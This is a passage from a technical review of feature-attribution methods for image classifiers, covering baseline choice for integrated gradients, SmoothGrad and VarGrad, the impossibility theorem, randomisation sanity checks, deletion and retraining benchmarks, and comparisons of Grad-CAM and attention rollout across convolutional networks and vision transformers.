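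|---|---|---|---|
| Black image | 0.264 | 0.277 | 0.024 |
| Images from the data (expected gradients) | 0.174 | 0.372 | 0.056 |
| One noise image | 0.127 | 0.347 | 0.074 |
| Average over 16 noise images | 0.090 | 0.458 | 0.207 |

One noise image takes no more computation than a black image and did better on all three measures. Averaging over 16 noise images takes 16 times as many gradients. Part of the advantage may come from the test, which replaced pixels with the average colour of the training data. The noise is centred on mid-grey, which is closer to that colour than black is. Even the best correlation is low, and the black reference's correlation fell to 0.001 on ImageNet with the transformer.

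The same experiments tested curved paths produced by image generators, which some researchers had proposed to avoid unnatural images between the reference and the input. Kavak and Wachinger kept the generator's reference but replaced the curved path with a straight one. With one generator, the results improved in 33 of 48 comparisons and worsened in 3. With the other, they improved in 10 and worsened in 13. The reference had a more consistent effect than the path, which fits the mathematics because the reference determines the total f(x) − f(x′) and the path only affects how that total is divided among the features.

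How much the reference matters also seems to depend on the network. *Entropy-Regularized Integrated Gradients for Stable Feature Attribution* (2026) tried twelve references with a variant of the method and found no consistent pattern across networks. On EVA-02, a vision transformer, five references of uniform colour had deletion scores between 0.537 and 0.538, while a copy of the image with its windows shuffled had a worse score of 0.659.

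Other proposals define the reference by the network's output. *FRInGe* (2026) searches for the point where the predicted probabilities are as uncertain as possible. *Guidelines For The Choice Of The Baseline in XAI Attribution Methods* (2025) recommends a realistic input on the boundary between two classes, so that the attributions explain why the network chose one class over the other. In its synthetic image test, such a reference gave only positive attributions, as expected, while a random one gave both signs. All-positive attributions make the heatmap easier to read, but they are not evidence that it is more faithful, because a feature can count against the predicted class.

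None of these references is right for every purpose, so the sensible choice is the one that matches what the user wants to replace the input with. In a linear model, for example, input×gradient correctly ranks the effects of setting each input to zero. Adding random noise between 0 and 1 to an input instead changes the output by half the input's weight on average, so the plain gradient gives the correct ranking. Picard, Boissin and colleagues (2025) prove in *Back to the Baseline* that the best method for a deletion test on a linear model depends on the replacement in this way.

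### SmoothGrad and VarGrad

SmoothGrad averages gradients too, but over noisy copies of the input instead of a path from a reference. Smilkov, Thorat and colleagues (2017), in *SmoothGrad*, observed that the gradient for one pixel could change sharply between two images that looked identical. They proposed averaging over n copies with random noise ε of standard deviation σ:

SmoothGrad = (1/n) Σₖ ∇f(x + εₖ)

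SmoothGrad gave the clearest heatmaps with about 50 noisy copies of the input and noise of 10–20% of the pixel range. These results were judged by eye, so they support the claim that SmoothGrad makes heatmaps more coherent but don't show whether the heatmaps are faithful to the network.

With many noisy copies of the input, SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the network's average output over noisy inputs, rather than the gradient of the network itself. In the saturated example at x = 2, the slope is 1 when the noise pushes x below 1 and 0 otherwise. SmoothGrad therefore equals the probability of landing below 1, which is 0.16 for σ = 1 and 0.02 for σ = 0.5. It can detect saturation only if the noise reaches beyond the flat region. SmoothGrad estimates the gradient of the average output only if the slopes keep their signs. Slopes of +1 and −1 average to 0, but their absolute values, which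 people often plot, average to 1.

Seo, Choe and colleagues (2018), in *Noise-adding Methods of Saliency Map as Series of Higher Order Partial Derivative*, argue that SmoothGrad does not smooth the gradient. They expand it into the original gradient plus terms with higher derivatives, and find no smoothing term among them. They seem to misread their own result. In one dimension the expansion begins f′(x) + (σ²/2)f‴(x), and averaging a smooth f′ over Gaussian noise gives the same series.

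Seo and colleagues' more useful result concerns VarGrad, which takes the variance of the noisy gradients instead of their mean. They show that VarGrad depends only on the higher derivatives. For f = 5x, every noisy gradient is 5, so SmoothGrad gives 5 and VarGrad gives 0, even though x alone determines the output. VarGrad measures how much the slope varies near the input. A high value indicates that the gradient is a poor guide to larger changes there, but it does not estimate how any change to the feature would affect the output.

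### The impossibility theorem

A positive attribution from a complete and linear method does not, in general, show that increasing the feature would increase the output, although people often read it that way. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove this limitation in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024). "Linear" here means that if a model is a sum of separate functions of each feature, each feature gets the attribution it would get from its own function alone. The result covers integrated gradients and also SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many subsets of the other features.

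In the theorem, a user sees only a feature's attribution and has to decide which of two descriptions, such as "rising" or "falling", fits the model's behaviour near x. The theorem assumes that the feature can vary continuously around x, that the reference (or at least some of the references, if there are several) lies outside that neighbourhood, and that the class of possible models is rich enough to combine any behaviour near x with bends elsewhere. Under these conditions, no decision rule can guarantee a better trade-off between its two kinds of error than guessing at random.

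Two models with one feature show how the proof works. Let the input be x = 2 and the reference be 0. Model A is the line f(x) = x/2. Model B rises from 0 at x = 0 to 2 at x = 1, then falls with slope −1 and reaches 1 at x = 2.

| | f(0) | f(2) | Complete attribution | Gradient at x = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Model A | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1/2 |
| Model B | 0 | 1 | 1 | −1 |

Because of completeness, every such method must assign x an attribution of 1 in both cases, although a small increase in x raises the output of A and lowers that of B. The plain gradient is positive for A and negative for B. Linearity extends the argument to models with many features, because if a model uses only one feature, that feature must receive the same attribution as in the one-feature model.

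The richness assumption matters because model B must bend between the reference and x. If every model were a straight line, an attribution of 1 over a distance of 2 would imply a slope of 1/2 everywhere. A ReLU network can bend far from x, which lets it produce any total attribution without changing its behaviour near x. Bilodeau and colleagues note that networks of moderate size can reproduce any piecewise linear function, so the assumption holds for most networks used in practice.

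The guarantee has to hold for every model in the class, but training might never produce the models that violate it. To check, Bilodeau and colleagues trained ten networks on each of eight data sets and varied single features by up to 10% of their range. They tested how well each attribution method could predict whether raising or lowering a feature would increase the output, and whether the output was unusually sensitive to that feature. Integrated gradients and SHAP were close to random guessing in almost every case. The gradient and SmoothGrad were sometimes much better on tabular data, but every method was close to chance on images. The image test changed one pixel at a time, so it is weak evidence about whether a heatmap highlights the right region.

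Integrated gradients keep their original meaning despite the theorem. In both models above, replacing x = 2 with the reference lowers the output by 1. But this comparison does not justify a claim about the effect of small changes near x.

### Optimising for the question

Bilodeau and colleagues suggest defining the question precisely and then using a method that answers it directly. The simplest such method is to run the model on many nearby inputs. For ten features and a model with a known maximum slope, they calculate that about 20,000 runs would detect a 1% change in output caused by a 5% change in the features more than 90% of the time, with no false alarms. This takes far more computation than a backward pass, but the guarantee holds even for difficult models.

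*Matryoshka Attribution* (Arora, Acharya and colleagues, 2026) learns the scores instead, to find which parts of a language model are enough to preserve its behaviour. At each training step, it picks a random number k, keeps roughly the k highest-scoring parts, and blends the others with their values from a different input. It then adjusts the scores by gradient descent to reduce how much of the behaviour is lost. It scored 5.6 on a public benchmark for this task, against 1.95 for the runner-up.

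Arora and colleagues argue that the impossibility theorem does not apply to their method because only the order of the scores matters, so the scores need not sum to a particular value, and because the user chooses the loss to fit the question. They are right that the theorem does not cover the method, but that does not guarantee that the method will succeed. The benchmark shows that it works for the question it was trained on. To find out whether a small increase in one part would raise the output, the user would need to choose a different loss and train again.

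## Testing heatmaps with randomised networks and removed pixels

An attribution method can satisfy every axiom and still produce a poor heatmap for a particular network, so researchers also test heatmaps by experiment. Some replace the network's trained weights with random numbers and check whether the heatmap changes. Others remove the pixels that the heatmap ranks highest and check whether the prediction changes.

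### Randomising the weights and the labels

An edge detector is a simple filter that marks sharp changes in an image. It uses no neural network, so it cannot explain one, but Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) noticed in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* that its output looks strikingly like some heatmaps. They proposed two checks that an edge detector would fail.

The weight check replaces the trained weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output to the input, and computes a new heatmap after each step. A variant randomises only one layer at a time and keeps the trained weights in the others. The label check trains a second network on the same images with shuffled labels until it has memorised more than 95% of them. This network does no better than chance on new images, so its heatmaps should differ from the original network's if heatmaps reflect what a network has learned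 about the labels.

Adebayo and colleagues ran the weight check on Inception v3 trained on ImageNet. They ran both checks on a small convolutional network and a fully connected network trained on handwritten digits (MNIST) and pictures of clothing (Fashion MNIST). They compared heatmaps by the rank correlation of the pixel scores, with and without their signs, and by two measures of visual similarity. One was the structural similarity index (SSIM), which compares the means, variances and covariance of small patches.

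| Method | After randomising the weights | After training on shuffled labels |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient | Changed | Changed substantially |
| Grad-CAM | Changed | Changed, with more scattered highlights |
| Input×gradient and integrated gradients | Looked similar, but the signs changed | Signs changed, but the object stayed visible |
| Guided backpropagation | Did not change | Changed, but still highlighted plausible parts |

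For integrated gradients on Inception v3, the signed rank correlation fell to zero almost as soon as the top layers were randomised, yet the outline of a bird was still visible after many more layers had been randomised. The outline remains because the method multiplies gradients by the input. In an MNIST image the background is zero, so with a zero reference every background pixel scores zero whatever the weights are. Adebayo and colleagues confirmed that an image multiplied by random numbers still looks like the original image.

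Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, found that the result for guided backpropagation was partly due to a bug in the code that kept the heatmaps identical even when the early layers were random. In their own runs on VGG-16, randomising the last layer, which produces the class scores, still did not change the heatmap.

### Why guided backpropagation redraws the image

In an ordinary backward pass, a ReLU blocks the derivative if its input was negative during the forward pass. Guided backpropagation also blocks derivatives that are themselves negative. If z was the input to the ReLU and R is the derivative arriving from the layer above, the ReLU passes down

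T = R if z > 0 and R > 0, otherwise T = 0

This removes much of the noise, but T is no longer the gradient of anything the network computes. Nie, Zhang and Patel (2018) proved in *A Theoretical Explanation for Perplexing Behaviors of Backpropagation-based Visualizations* that in a convolutional network with one hidden layer, random weights and many filters, the result is approximately the input image, whichever class the user selects.

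A patch of two pixels with values (1, 0) shows why. Suppose the network has the filters (1, 1), (1, −1), (−1, 1) and (−1, −1), each twice, once with an output weight of +1 and once with −1. Only (1, 1) and (1, −1) respond positively to the patch, so the ReLU switches off the others. The plain gradient adds each active filter once and subtracts it once, which gives (0, 0). Guided backpropagation drops the copies with negative output weights and gives (1, 1) + (1, −1) = (2, 0), the patch at twice the brightness. With random filters, the active ones also point towards the patch on average, but the plain gradient cancels only partly and leaves noise.

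This effect requires small filters, because a network needs few filters to redraw a small patch. In the experiments, a random convolutional network with 64 filters redrew a cat better than a random fully connected network with 70,000 hidden units.

In a trained network, guided backpropagation copies only part of the image, because the convolutional layers don't respond to some patches, such as those without edges. The selected class still has little influence on the heatmap. Nie and colleagues altered a picture of a panda imperceptibly so that VGG-16 labelled it "busby", a kind of hat. The gradient changed a great deal, but the guided backpropagation heatmap hardly changed. Much of the fine detail in Guided Grad-CAM, which multiplies the guided backpropagation and Grad-CAM heatmaps together, therefore comes from the image.

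Sixt and colleagues found a different cause for the same symptom in several versions of layer-wise relevance propagation. This method passes scores backwards in proportion to each unit's contribution. Some versions pass back only positive contributions, so each layer multiplies the scores by a matrix of non-negative numbers. For example, multiplying three times by the matrix with rows (2, 1) and (1, 2) turns the scores (1, 0) into (14, 13) and the scores (0, 1) into (13, 14), so two very different starting points end up almost the same. After many layers, the choice of class affects only the overall brightness of the heatmap. On VGG-16 and ResNet-50, the affected methods gave nearly identical heatmaps for the correct class and a random one. The ordinary gradient avoids this problem because its positive and negative terms can cancel.

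### What passing or failing the checks means

The outcome of the weight check can depend on the images used. An MNIST image contains only a digit, so heatmaps for a trained network and a random one may both highlight the digit even if the method works. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, therefore trained a network to distinguish whole digits from digits with the bottom half erased. Its guided backpropagation heatmaps clearly differed from those of a random network. This is consistent with the theory, since trained convolutional layers control which patches guided backpropagation redraws. They compared different networks, whereas the panda experiment changed the predicted class within one network.

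In *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022) object to ranking methods by how much their heatmaps change when the network is randomised. Two unrelated noise images have almost no covariance, so their SSIM is close to the lowest possible value, and a method that outputs noise scores very well. Randomising from the top also leaves the lower layers intact. If those layers don't respond to the flat surface of a lake, no later layer can, and a faithful heatmap should stay blank there. In ResNet-34, skip connections carry information past each block of layers. After Binder and colleagues randomised a single layer, the class scores still correlated with the originals, so a faithful heatmap should also have stayed similar.

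They also blurred the 30 highest-scoring regions of ImageNet photographs and measured the network's loss of confidence. Guided backpropagation beat the gradient, input×gradient and integrated gradients on this test. ImageNet photographs usually show objects of only one class, as Sixt and colleagues point out, so a method that ignores the class can do well by highlighting the object's edges, which are likely to matter to the prediction.

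Binder and colleagues recommend using the weight check only as a yes-or-no test. A failure is informative if randomising the weights changed the output but not the heatmap, because the heatmap then cannot explain what the trained weights contributed. A pass shows only that the heatmap depends on the weights, and even a method that used the weights to seed a random number generator would pass. *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) therefore overstates its evidence when it treats low similarity after randomisation as a sign that its heatmaps mark "what the model sees".

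### Deletion and insertion curves

Removal tests compare the heatmap with the network's behaviour more directly. A deletion test removes patches from the highest score to the lowest and plots the network's confidence after each step. An insertion test starts from an empty image and restores the patches in the same order. A good heatmap has a small area under the deletion curve and a large area under the insertion curve.

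Suppose an image has four patches and the network is 90% confident in its prediction. If removing the patches one at a time in one heatmap's order gives confidences of 30%, 20%, 10% and 10%, the area under the confidence curve is 0.275. If another heatmap's order gives 90%, 80%, 70% and 10%, the area is 0.725. The two areas differ only because the patches were removed in a different order, so the test checks the ranking of the scores but not their sizes.

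The main objection is again that confidence may fall because the altered image is unfamiliar to the network. Hooker, Erhan and colleagues (2018) measured how large this effect can be in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks*. When they replaced a random 90% of the pixels in ImageNet photographs with the average colour, the accuracy of a ResNet-50 fell from 76.68% to 0.5%. A new ResNet-50 trained on images damaged in the same way reached 63.53%, so most of the information needed for classification was still in the images, but the original network could not use it.

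### Retraining after removal

Hooker and colleagues built this retraining into a benchmark called ROAR (RemOve And Retrain). It has four steps.

1. Compute a heatmap for every training and test image.
2. Replace the highest-scoring 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% of each image's pixels with the average colour.
3. Train new networks from scratch on the altered images, five for each setting.
4. Compare their test accuracy with the accuracy after random removal. A better heatmap should cause a larger drop.

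The first test used artificial data with 16 features, of which only four carried information about the label, and a ranking that put those four last. Without retraining, accuracy fell quickly as features were removed, which made this worst possible ranking look good. With retraining, accuracy stayed level until removal reached the informative features, at 75%.

On ImageNet and on data sets of birds and food, the gradient, integrated gradients and guided backpropagation all did worse than random removal and no better than an edge detector. SmoothGrad did not help, but VarGrad and a version of SmoothGrad that squares the gradients before averaging did far better than random removal.

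VarGrad does surprisingly well for a method that gives a score of zero to any feature that affects the output linearly. The shape of the removed area may explain much of VarGrad's success. Hooker and colleagues noticed that VarGrad and squared SmoothGrad tended to remove whole objects, while the other methods removed scattered pixels. *On Pitfalls of RemOve-And-Retrain* (Song, Cha and Seo, 2023) compared two kinds of random removal on bird photographs, neither of which used any information about a network. With half of each image removed, retrained networks reached 71.0% accuracy if the missing pixels were scattered and 28.2% if they formed one rectangle.

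They then blurred existing heatmaps, which cannot add information about the network either. Blurring improved the ROAR result in 76 of 81 comparisons. It also improved 78 of 81 results on ROAD, a later benchmark that fills in removed pixels by noisy interpolation instead of with a fixed colour.

The retrained network can also learn to recognise the class from the shape of the missing area, a flaw that *Geometric Remove-and-Retrain (GOAR)* (2024) describes and ROAD addresses. If a heatmap traces a bird's outline, removing those pixels leaves the outline visible. This leak could partly explain why three standard methods did worse than random removal, which leaves no such shape.

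Even with a perfect replacement for the missing pixels, the retrained network would still be a different network. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) warns that conclusions drawn from it may not hold for the original. For example, a faithful heatmap for the classifier that recognised wolves by the snow marks the snow, but after the snow is removed, a new network can learn to recognise wolves by their ears. Accuracy then hardly drops, so ROAR gives the faithful heatmap a bad score.

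Hooker and colleagues acknowledge that the networks differ, but argue that if accuracy drops, the removed pixels were very likely informative to the original network, and that accuracy should drop sharply once all the redundant features are gone. That is reasonable for large drops, apart from the effect of shape, but a small drop is weak evidence about the original network. Sarpong and Commey call ROAR one of the more defensible tests of faithfulness because it controls for unfamiliar images, but it seems better suited to finding which pixels in a data set carry information about the label.

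### A breast MRI classifier under different protocols

Most users want to explain the network they already have, so they need a removal test that doesn't retrain it. The result of such a test depends on how it removes a patch. *Faithful Faithfulness Evaluations* (Poolpol, Detjen and Petersen, 2026) measured this dependence on a medical classifier. The model used one vision transformer to process each slice of a breast MRI scan and a second transformer to combine the slices. It classified scans as showing no lesion, a benign lesion or a malignant one. It was trained on 792 samples and reached 57% accuracy on 116 test samples.

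The comparison covered seven methods. Last-layer attention and attention rollout use only the transformer's attention weights, while Grad-SAM, GMAR and gradient attention rollout combine attention with gradients. The other two are Grad-CAM and HiResCAM. The deletion test removed patches in four ways: replacing them with an extreme dark value, an extreme bright value or the image's own minimum, or excluding them from the attention calculation (attention masking).

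| Order of removal | Black | Image minimum | White | Attention masking |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.355 | 0.476 | 0.409 | 0.512 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.347 | 0.323 | 0.332 | 0.336 |
| Gradient attention rollout | 0.346 | 0.327 | 0.342 | 0.336 |
| Grad-SAM | 0.352 | 0.377 | 0.373 | 0.412 |
| HiResCAM | 0.358 | 0.388 | 0.383 | 0.417 |

The numbers are deletion areas, so lower is better. The table omits GMAR because the paper gives two different results for it with attention masking, 0.412 and about 0.445. With black patches, every method did about as well as removing patches in random order. All the areas were close to 1/3, which would fit a network that guesses among three classes as soon as black patches appear. With attention masking, random removal did the least damage, and the areas differed clearly between methods.

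In Poolpol and colleagues' results, the choice of replacement mainly determined whether the test could distinguish good heatmaps from random ones. The test did this best with attention masking, which is probably the fairest of the four replacements, although a network trained on complete scans may still react unpredictably to missing patches. Poolpol and colleagues conclude more broadly that rankings depend strongly on the replacement, but Grad-CAM and gradient attention rollout were the best two in every column. Although these two swapped places, their confidence intervals overlapped each time.

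The ranking of gradient methods against attention weights was less stable. Attention weights are the same for every class, while gradient methods explain a chosen class. To remove this difference, Poolpol and colleagues averaged each gradient method's heatmaps over the three classes. With attention masking, the deletion area (lower is better) rose from 0.336 to 0.475 for Grad-CAM and from 0.336 to 0.409 for gradient attention rollout, compared with 0.407 for last-layer attention. They suggest that part of the gradient methods' advantage comes from being given the class. However, the averaged versions also used absolute gradients, so the loss of signs may have contributed to the increase.

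HiResCAM is exact on a convolutional network whose last convolutional layer feeds one linear layer, but on this transformer Grad-CAM was clearly better, and their confidence intervals did not overlap. This suggests that faithfulness may not carry over between architectures. Grad-CAM's advantage would have been hard to predict from the heatmaps. In the malignant example that Poolpol and colleagues show, every class-specific method highlighted the lesion, and Grad-CAM's highlight was the most diffuse.

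### Images with a known answer

All these tests are indirect because nobody knows which pixels of an ordinary photograph a network used. Yona and Greenfeld avoided this problem by building images in which only one object determined the label. They added a rectangle, a circle or nothing to MNIST digits, then trained one network to identify the addition and another to identify the digit. Both networks reached 99% accuracy. They also combined pairs of small ImageNet photographs, such as an espresso and a baboon, and always took the label from the photograph in one group of classes, in this case the espresso.

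In the examples shown, both the gradient and guided backpropagation highlighted the correct object, but how often this happened was not measured. The network for paired photographs was only about 77% accurate, so it is less certain what the heatmap should highlight in the images it got wrong. Easy tests may also fail to separate good methods from bad ones. In *Fast Hierarchical Games for Image Explanations* (2021), which used synthetic images and a simple network, every method passed the weight check.

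Synthetic images also remove the ambiguity that makes natural images difficult. The baboon appears independently of the espresso, but wolves often stand on snow, so a network that recognises wolves may use the animal, the snow or both. A method that picks the right one of two separate objects may still fail to show whether the network relied on the wolf's ears or the snow behind them.

Altering the network instead of the images makes it possible to partly check heatmaps for natural photographs. Taimeskhanov and colleagues built a partly disconnected network that cannot use the very bottom of the image, so any highlight there is an error. The correct heatmap for the rest of the image is still unknown.

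## Thirteen methods on one convolutional network and seven vision transformers

Most tests of gradient heatmaps have used convolutional networks, but many current image classifiers are vision transformers. In *Does Explainability Transfer?*, Nishankar, Pathirana and colleagues (2026) checked whether methods that do well on one kind also do well on the other. They ran 13 methods on eight trained classifiers, using the same 1,000 photographs for each, and always explained the class that the network predicted.

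Six of the methods use pixel gradients: saliency, input×gradient, integrated gradients, SmoothGrad, VarGrad and GradientSHAP. Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ use gradients at a late layer. Attention rollout and AttnLRP (layer-wise relevance propagation with special rules for attention) need a transformer's attention weights. The other three change the image and run the network again. Occlusion covers one region at a time, RISE covers many random regions at once and averages the masks weighted by the resulting scores, and LIME fits a linear model to the scores of partly covered images.

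ResNet-50 is the convolutional network, and ViT-B/16 is the standard vision transformer. The other six networks change how tokens exchange information. Swin-B restricts attention to small windows, PVT-v2 reduces the number of tokens each token attends to, MaxViT combines local attention with attention across a sparse grid, and MobileViT-v2 mixes attention with convolution. EfficientViT-B1 and EfficientViT-B2 use linear attention, which takes less compute than standard attention.

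### Grad-CAM without feature maps

Grad-CAM needs a stack of feature maps, which a plain vision transformer does not have. ViT-B/16 cuts a 224-by-224-pixel image into 14 × 14 patches and represents each patch as a token, a list of 768 numbers. The usual adaptation arranges the patch tokens in the 14 × 14 grid and treats each of the 768 positions in the list as one feature map. The averaging and weighting then work as they do in a convolutional network.

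The choice of layer for Grad-CAM matters more in ViT-B/16 than in the convolutional network. ViT-B/16 has an extra class token, which collects information from the patches through attention, and the final classifier uses only this token. After the last layer, changing a patch token cannot affect the logit, so the gradient at every patch is zero and the heatmap is blank. Nishankar and colleagues therefore computed Grad-CAM at the input to the last layer, where the patches can still influence the class token.

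*Grad-CAM for Vision Transformers* (Wall, Wang and colleagues, 2026) shows that varying the layer, the location within the layer and the way of averaging the gradients can produce well over 100 different heatmaps for one image and one class on ViT-B/16. For a photograph of a terrier, some heatmaps marked the dog and others looked almost like negatives of those. Some choices matter little. *LeGrad* (2024), for example, reports only a marginal difference between including and excluding the class token when averaging the gradients. Wall and colleagues found that only 26 of 175 papers applying Grad-CAM or a close relative to vision transformers justified their adaptation or cited one.

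### A peak in a box and energy in an outline

Nishankar and colleagues measured localisation in two ways. The Pointing Game takes the highest-scoring pixel of a heatmap and counts a hit if that pixel lies inside the rectangle around the object. The test is easy because the rectangles cover 59% of the image on average. Randomly placed points scored 0.61 in the benchmark, and always pointing at the centre would probably score higher, since most objects are near the centre.

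The energy score uses the whole heatmap and the object's exact outline. If a(p) is the attribution of pixel p, without its sign, the score is

energy = Σ a(p) over pixels on the object / Σ a(p) over all pixels

A uniform heatmap's score equals the fraction of the image that the object covers, which averages 0.18. The table gives both localisation scores and the faithfulness estimate for Grad-CAM, and the energy score for VarGrad.

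| Network | Grad-CAM, Pointing Game | Grad-CAM, energy | VarGrad, energy | Grad-CAM, faithfulness estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50 | 0.98 | 0.58 | 0.58 | 0.229 |
| ViT-B/16 | 0.93 | 0.56 | 0.40 | 0.013 |
| Swin-B | 1.00 | 0.51 | 0.39 | 0.052 |
| PVT-v2 | 0.84 | 0.43 | 0.53 | −0.005 |
| MaxViT-S | 1.00 | 0.60 | 0.44 | −0.093 |
| MobileViT-v2 | 1.00 | 0.55 | 0.55 | −0.005 |
| EfficientViT-B1 | 0.70 | 0.39 | 0.54 | 0.149 |
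| EfficientViT-B2 | 0.55 | 0.27 | 0.57 | 0.114 |

In the Pointing Game, Grad-CAM scored perfectly on three of the transformers but did worse than a random point on EfficientViT-B2. Its energy score was also poor on EfficientViT-B2, but was not perfect on the other three. On Swin-B, about half of the heatmap's energy lay off the object. Nishankar and colleagues computed the energy score for only six methods, excluding all those that cover parts of the image, and none of the six scored above 0.60 on any network. VarGrad equalled or beat Grad-CAM on five of the eight networks.

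A method can also do badly on one score and reasonably well on the other. On ViT-B/16, Grad-CAM++ scored 0.49 in the Pointing Game, which Nishankar and colleagues describe as a collapse, but its energy score was 0.44, higher than VarGrad's and far above the 0.18 of a uniform heatmap. Much of the heatmap was in the right place even though its brightest pixel often wasn't.

Nishankar and colleagues ranked the methods on each network by Pointing Game score, then correlated the rankings for every pair of networks to see whether they transfer. The mean correlation was 0.35, where 1 would be perfect transfer and 0 no relationship. Between ResNet-50 and EfficientViT-B2 it was 0.17. On ResNet-50, eight of the eleven applicable methods scored between 0.92 and 0.98, so tiny differences decided much of that ranking, and rankings may transfer somewhat better than 0.35 suggests.

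### Faithfulness on the same networks

Nishankar and colleagues tested faithfulness separately. For their main measure, they changed random sets of pixels and correlated each set's summed attributions with the resulting change in output. The average correlations ranged from −0.072 to 0.085, and the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.57).

The settings made near-zero scores almost inevitable. Each correlation came from 20 runs, and each run changed only 224 input values, less than half a percent of the image. Correlations between 20 unrelated pairs of numbers have a standard deviation of about 0.23, and the benchmark's scores varied similarly from image to image, by 0.22 to 0.25. The test was therefore too weak to distinguish good heatmaps from bad ones, and the near-zero scores are not evidence that all the methods are unfaithful. Nishankar and colleagues also restrict their conclusion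 to these settings.

The faithfulness estimate in the table removes pixels in order of their scores, 448 at a time, and compares the scores with the changes in output. Grad-CAM did better on this measure on both EfficientViT networks, where it located objects badly, than on MaxViT, where it located them best. The differences between methods were not statistically significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.055), so this is weak evidence about faithfulness, but it is still a good reason not to infer faithfulness from localisation. Both faithfulness measures also used unsigned heatmaps, so they treated a pixel that lowers the class score as if it raised it.

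Occlusion gives a more direct comparison because its scores measure how covering a region changes the network's output. On EfficientViT-B2, the peak of the occlusion heatmap lay inside the object's rectangle in 88% of images, against 55% for Grad-CAM. The network's output did depend on the object, so Grad-CAM's misplaced peaks there are probably real errors. On MaxViT, the figures were 66% for occlusion and 100% for Grad-CAM. A perfect Pointing Game score may overstate Grad-CAM's accuracy, although covering a single region is a noisy test on a network that can use the rest of the image.

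The intervention methods were also slow. Occlusion took 11 seconds per image and integrated gradients half a second, compared with 0.03 seconds for Grad-CAM.

### Windows, linear attention and unstable weights

Swin-B has no class token. It averages its final 7-by-7 grid before classifying, so every position in the grid receives a gradient and Grad-CAM works much as it does on a convolutional network. The heatmaps have square blocks because each of the 49 values covers 32 by 32 pixels.

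Pixel gradients did worse on Swin-B than on ResNet-50, with saliency's energy score falling from 0.44 to 0.29. Nishankar and colleagues suggest that Swin's attention windows restrict the paths along which gradients travel between distant tokens and leave a window-shaped texture in the heatmap. But the windows cannot be the main cause of the low score, because saliency scored almost the same (0.30) on ViT-B/16, which has no attention windows.

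Grad-CAM's failure on EfficientViT seems to come from linear attention. Ordinary attention applies an exponential to the match score between two tokens, which exaggerates differences. If a token matches two patches with scores of 4 and 1, ordinary attention weights them about 20 to 1, while linear attention weights them 4 to 1. *EfficientViT* (2022) states that linear attention cannot produce concentrated attention maps and captures local information poorly, and adds convolutions to compensate.

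Information from the whole image therefore spreads over the final grid. Nishankar and colleagues measured how much feature strength varied between positions. The standard deviation divided by the mean, averaged over 20 images, was 0.29 on EfficientViT and 0.56 on Swin. When the features are nearly the same everywhere, small differences decide where Grad-CAM peaks, and a grid position may carry information about an object elsewhere in the image. This explanation fits the data, but nobody has tested it by changing only the type of attention in one network. Global mixing alone is not enough to cause the failure, because Grad-CAM scored 0.93 on ViT-B/16, which also mixes information globally.

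The robustness test produced the most extreme scores. The benchmark altered each image slightly three times and recorded the largest resulting change in the heatmap. For Grad-CAM++, this change averaged 0.19 on ResNet-50 and 17.18 on ViT-B/16. A few images account for most of the high ViT-B/16 average. In a second run with 100 images on ViT-B/16, the median was 2.0 and the largest value was 523.

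Nishankar and colleagues trace the instability to the division in the Grad-CAM++ weights, 1/(2 + gΣA). After a ReLU, the feature-map sum ΣA is never negative, so the denominator is at least 2 wherever the gradient g is positive. A transformer's token values can be negative, so the denominator can approach zero and the weight can become very large. The same could happen in Swin, but Grad-CAM++ was stable there. Nishankar and colleagues explain the difference by arguing that attention across all tokens makes a near-zero denominator more likely than Swin's attention within windows does.

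For plain Grad-CAM on ViT-B/16, the same measure was 1.94 in the main run and 0.27 in the second run, which used different code, so its apparent instability on that network comes mostly from the implementation. VarGrad reached 73.5 on Swin-B, which Nishankar and colleagues suggest is because noise moves tokens across window boundaries. This seems unlikely, since noise changes pixel values, not token positions.

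The networks differ in size as well as architecture, ranging from about 9 million to 88 million parameters, so size may explain part of any gap, such as the one between the two EfficientViT models. Methods that use random noise ran with a single seed. In the Pointing Game results, all 33 scores for PVT-v2, MobileViT-v2 and EfficientViT-B1 are multiples of 0.02. This would always happen with 50 images and almost never with 1,000, so these three columns may come from a smaller sample than the paper states.

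### Attention rollout and a conflicting result

Attention rollout needs no gradient. Abnar and Zuidema introduced it in *Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (2020) to estimate how information from the input tokens spreads through the layers. Each layer L has a table of attention weights, A_L, averaged over its heads. Because a layer also passes each token's old content forward, rollout mixes the table equally with the identity matrix I, which represents a token keeping its own content:

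R_L = ½(A_L + I) R_{L−1}, starting from R₀ = I

The class token's row in the final table gives the heatmap. Suppose the class token attends to two patches with weights of 0.8 and 0.2 in each of two layers, and the patches attend only to themselves. After one layer, the class token's row is 0.5 for itself, 0.4 for the first patch and 0.1 for the second. After two layers, it is 0.25, 0.6 and 0.15. The heatmap is the same for every class and contains no negative scores. It also doesn't account for the information that tokens pass on, so a patch can score highly even if its information has no effect on the logit.

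In the benchmark, rollout applied only to ViT-B/16. It was the most stable method there (0.090), but its Pointing Game score of 0.64 was close to chance. Jia, Zhao and Li (2026) judged rollout much more favourably in *Architecture-Aware Explanation Auditing for Industrial Visual Inspection*. They trained a small transformer, ViT-Tiny, to recognise defect patterns in maps of semiconductor wafers, then ran a deletion test that set pixels to zero, starting with the highest-scored. The table lists their deletion areas beside those of Poolpol and colleagues for the breast MRI classifier.

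| Order of removal | Wafer maps, pixels set to zero | Breast MRI, attention masking |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.480 | 0.512 |
| Attention rollout | 0.221 | 0.413 |
| Grad-CAM | 0.492 | 0.336 |

Grad-CAM was no better than random on the wafer maps but clearly better than rollout on the MRI scans. Jia and colleagues argue that an explanation is more faithful when it is based on the operations the network uses to route information, as rollout is based on attention. They describe Grad-CAM as a poor match for this kind of transformer.

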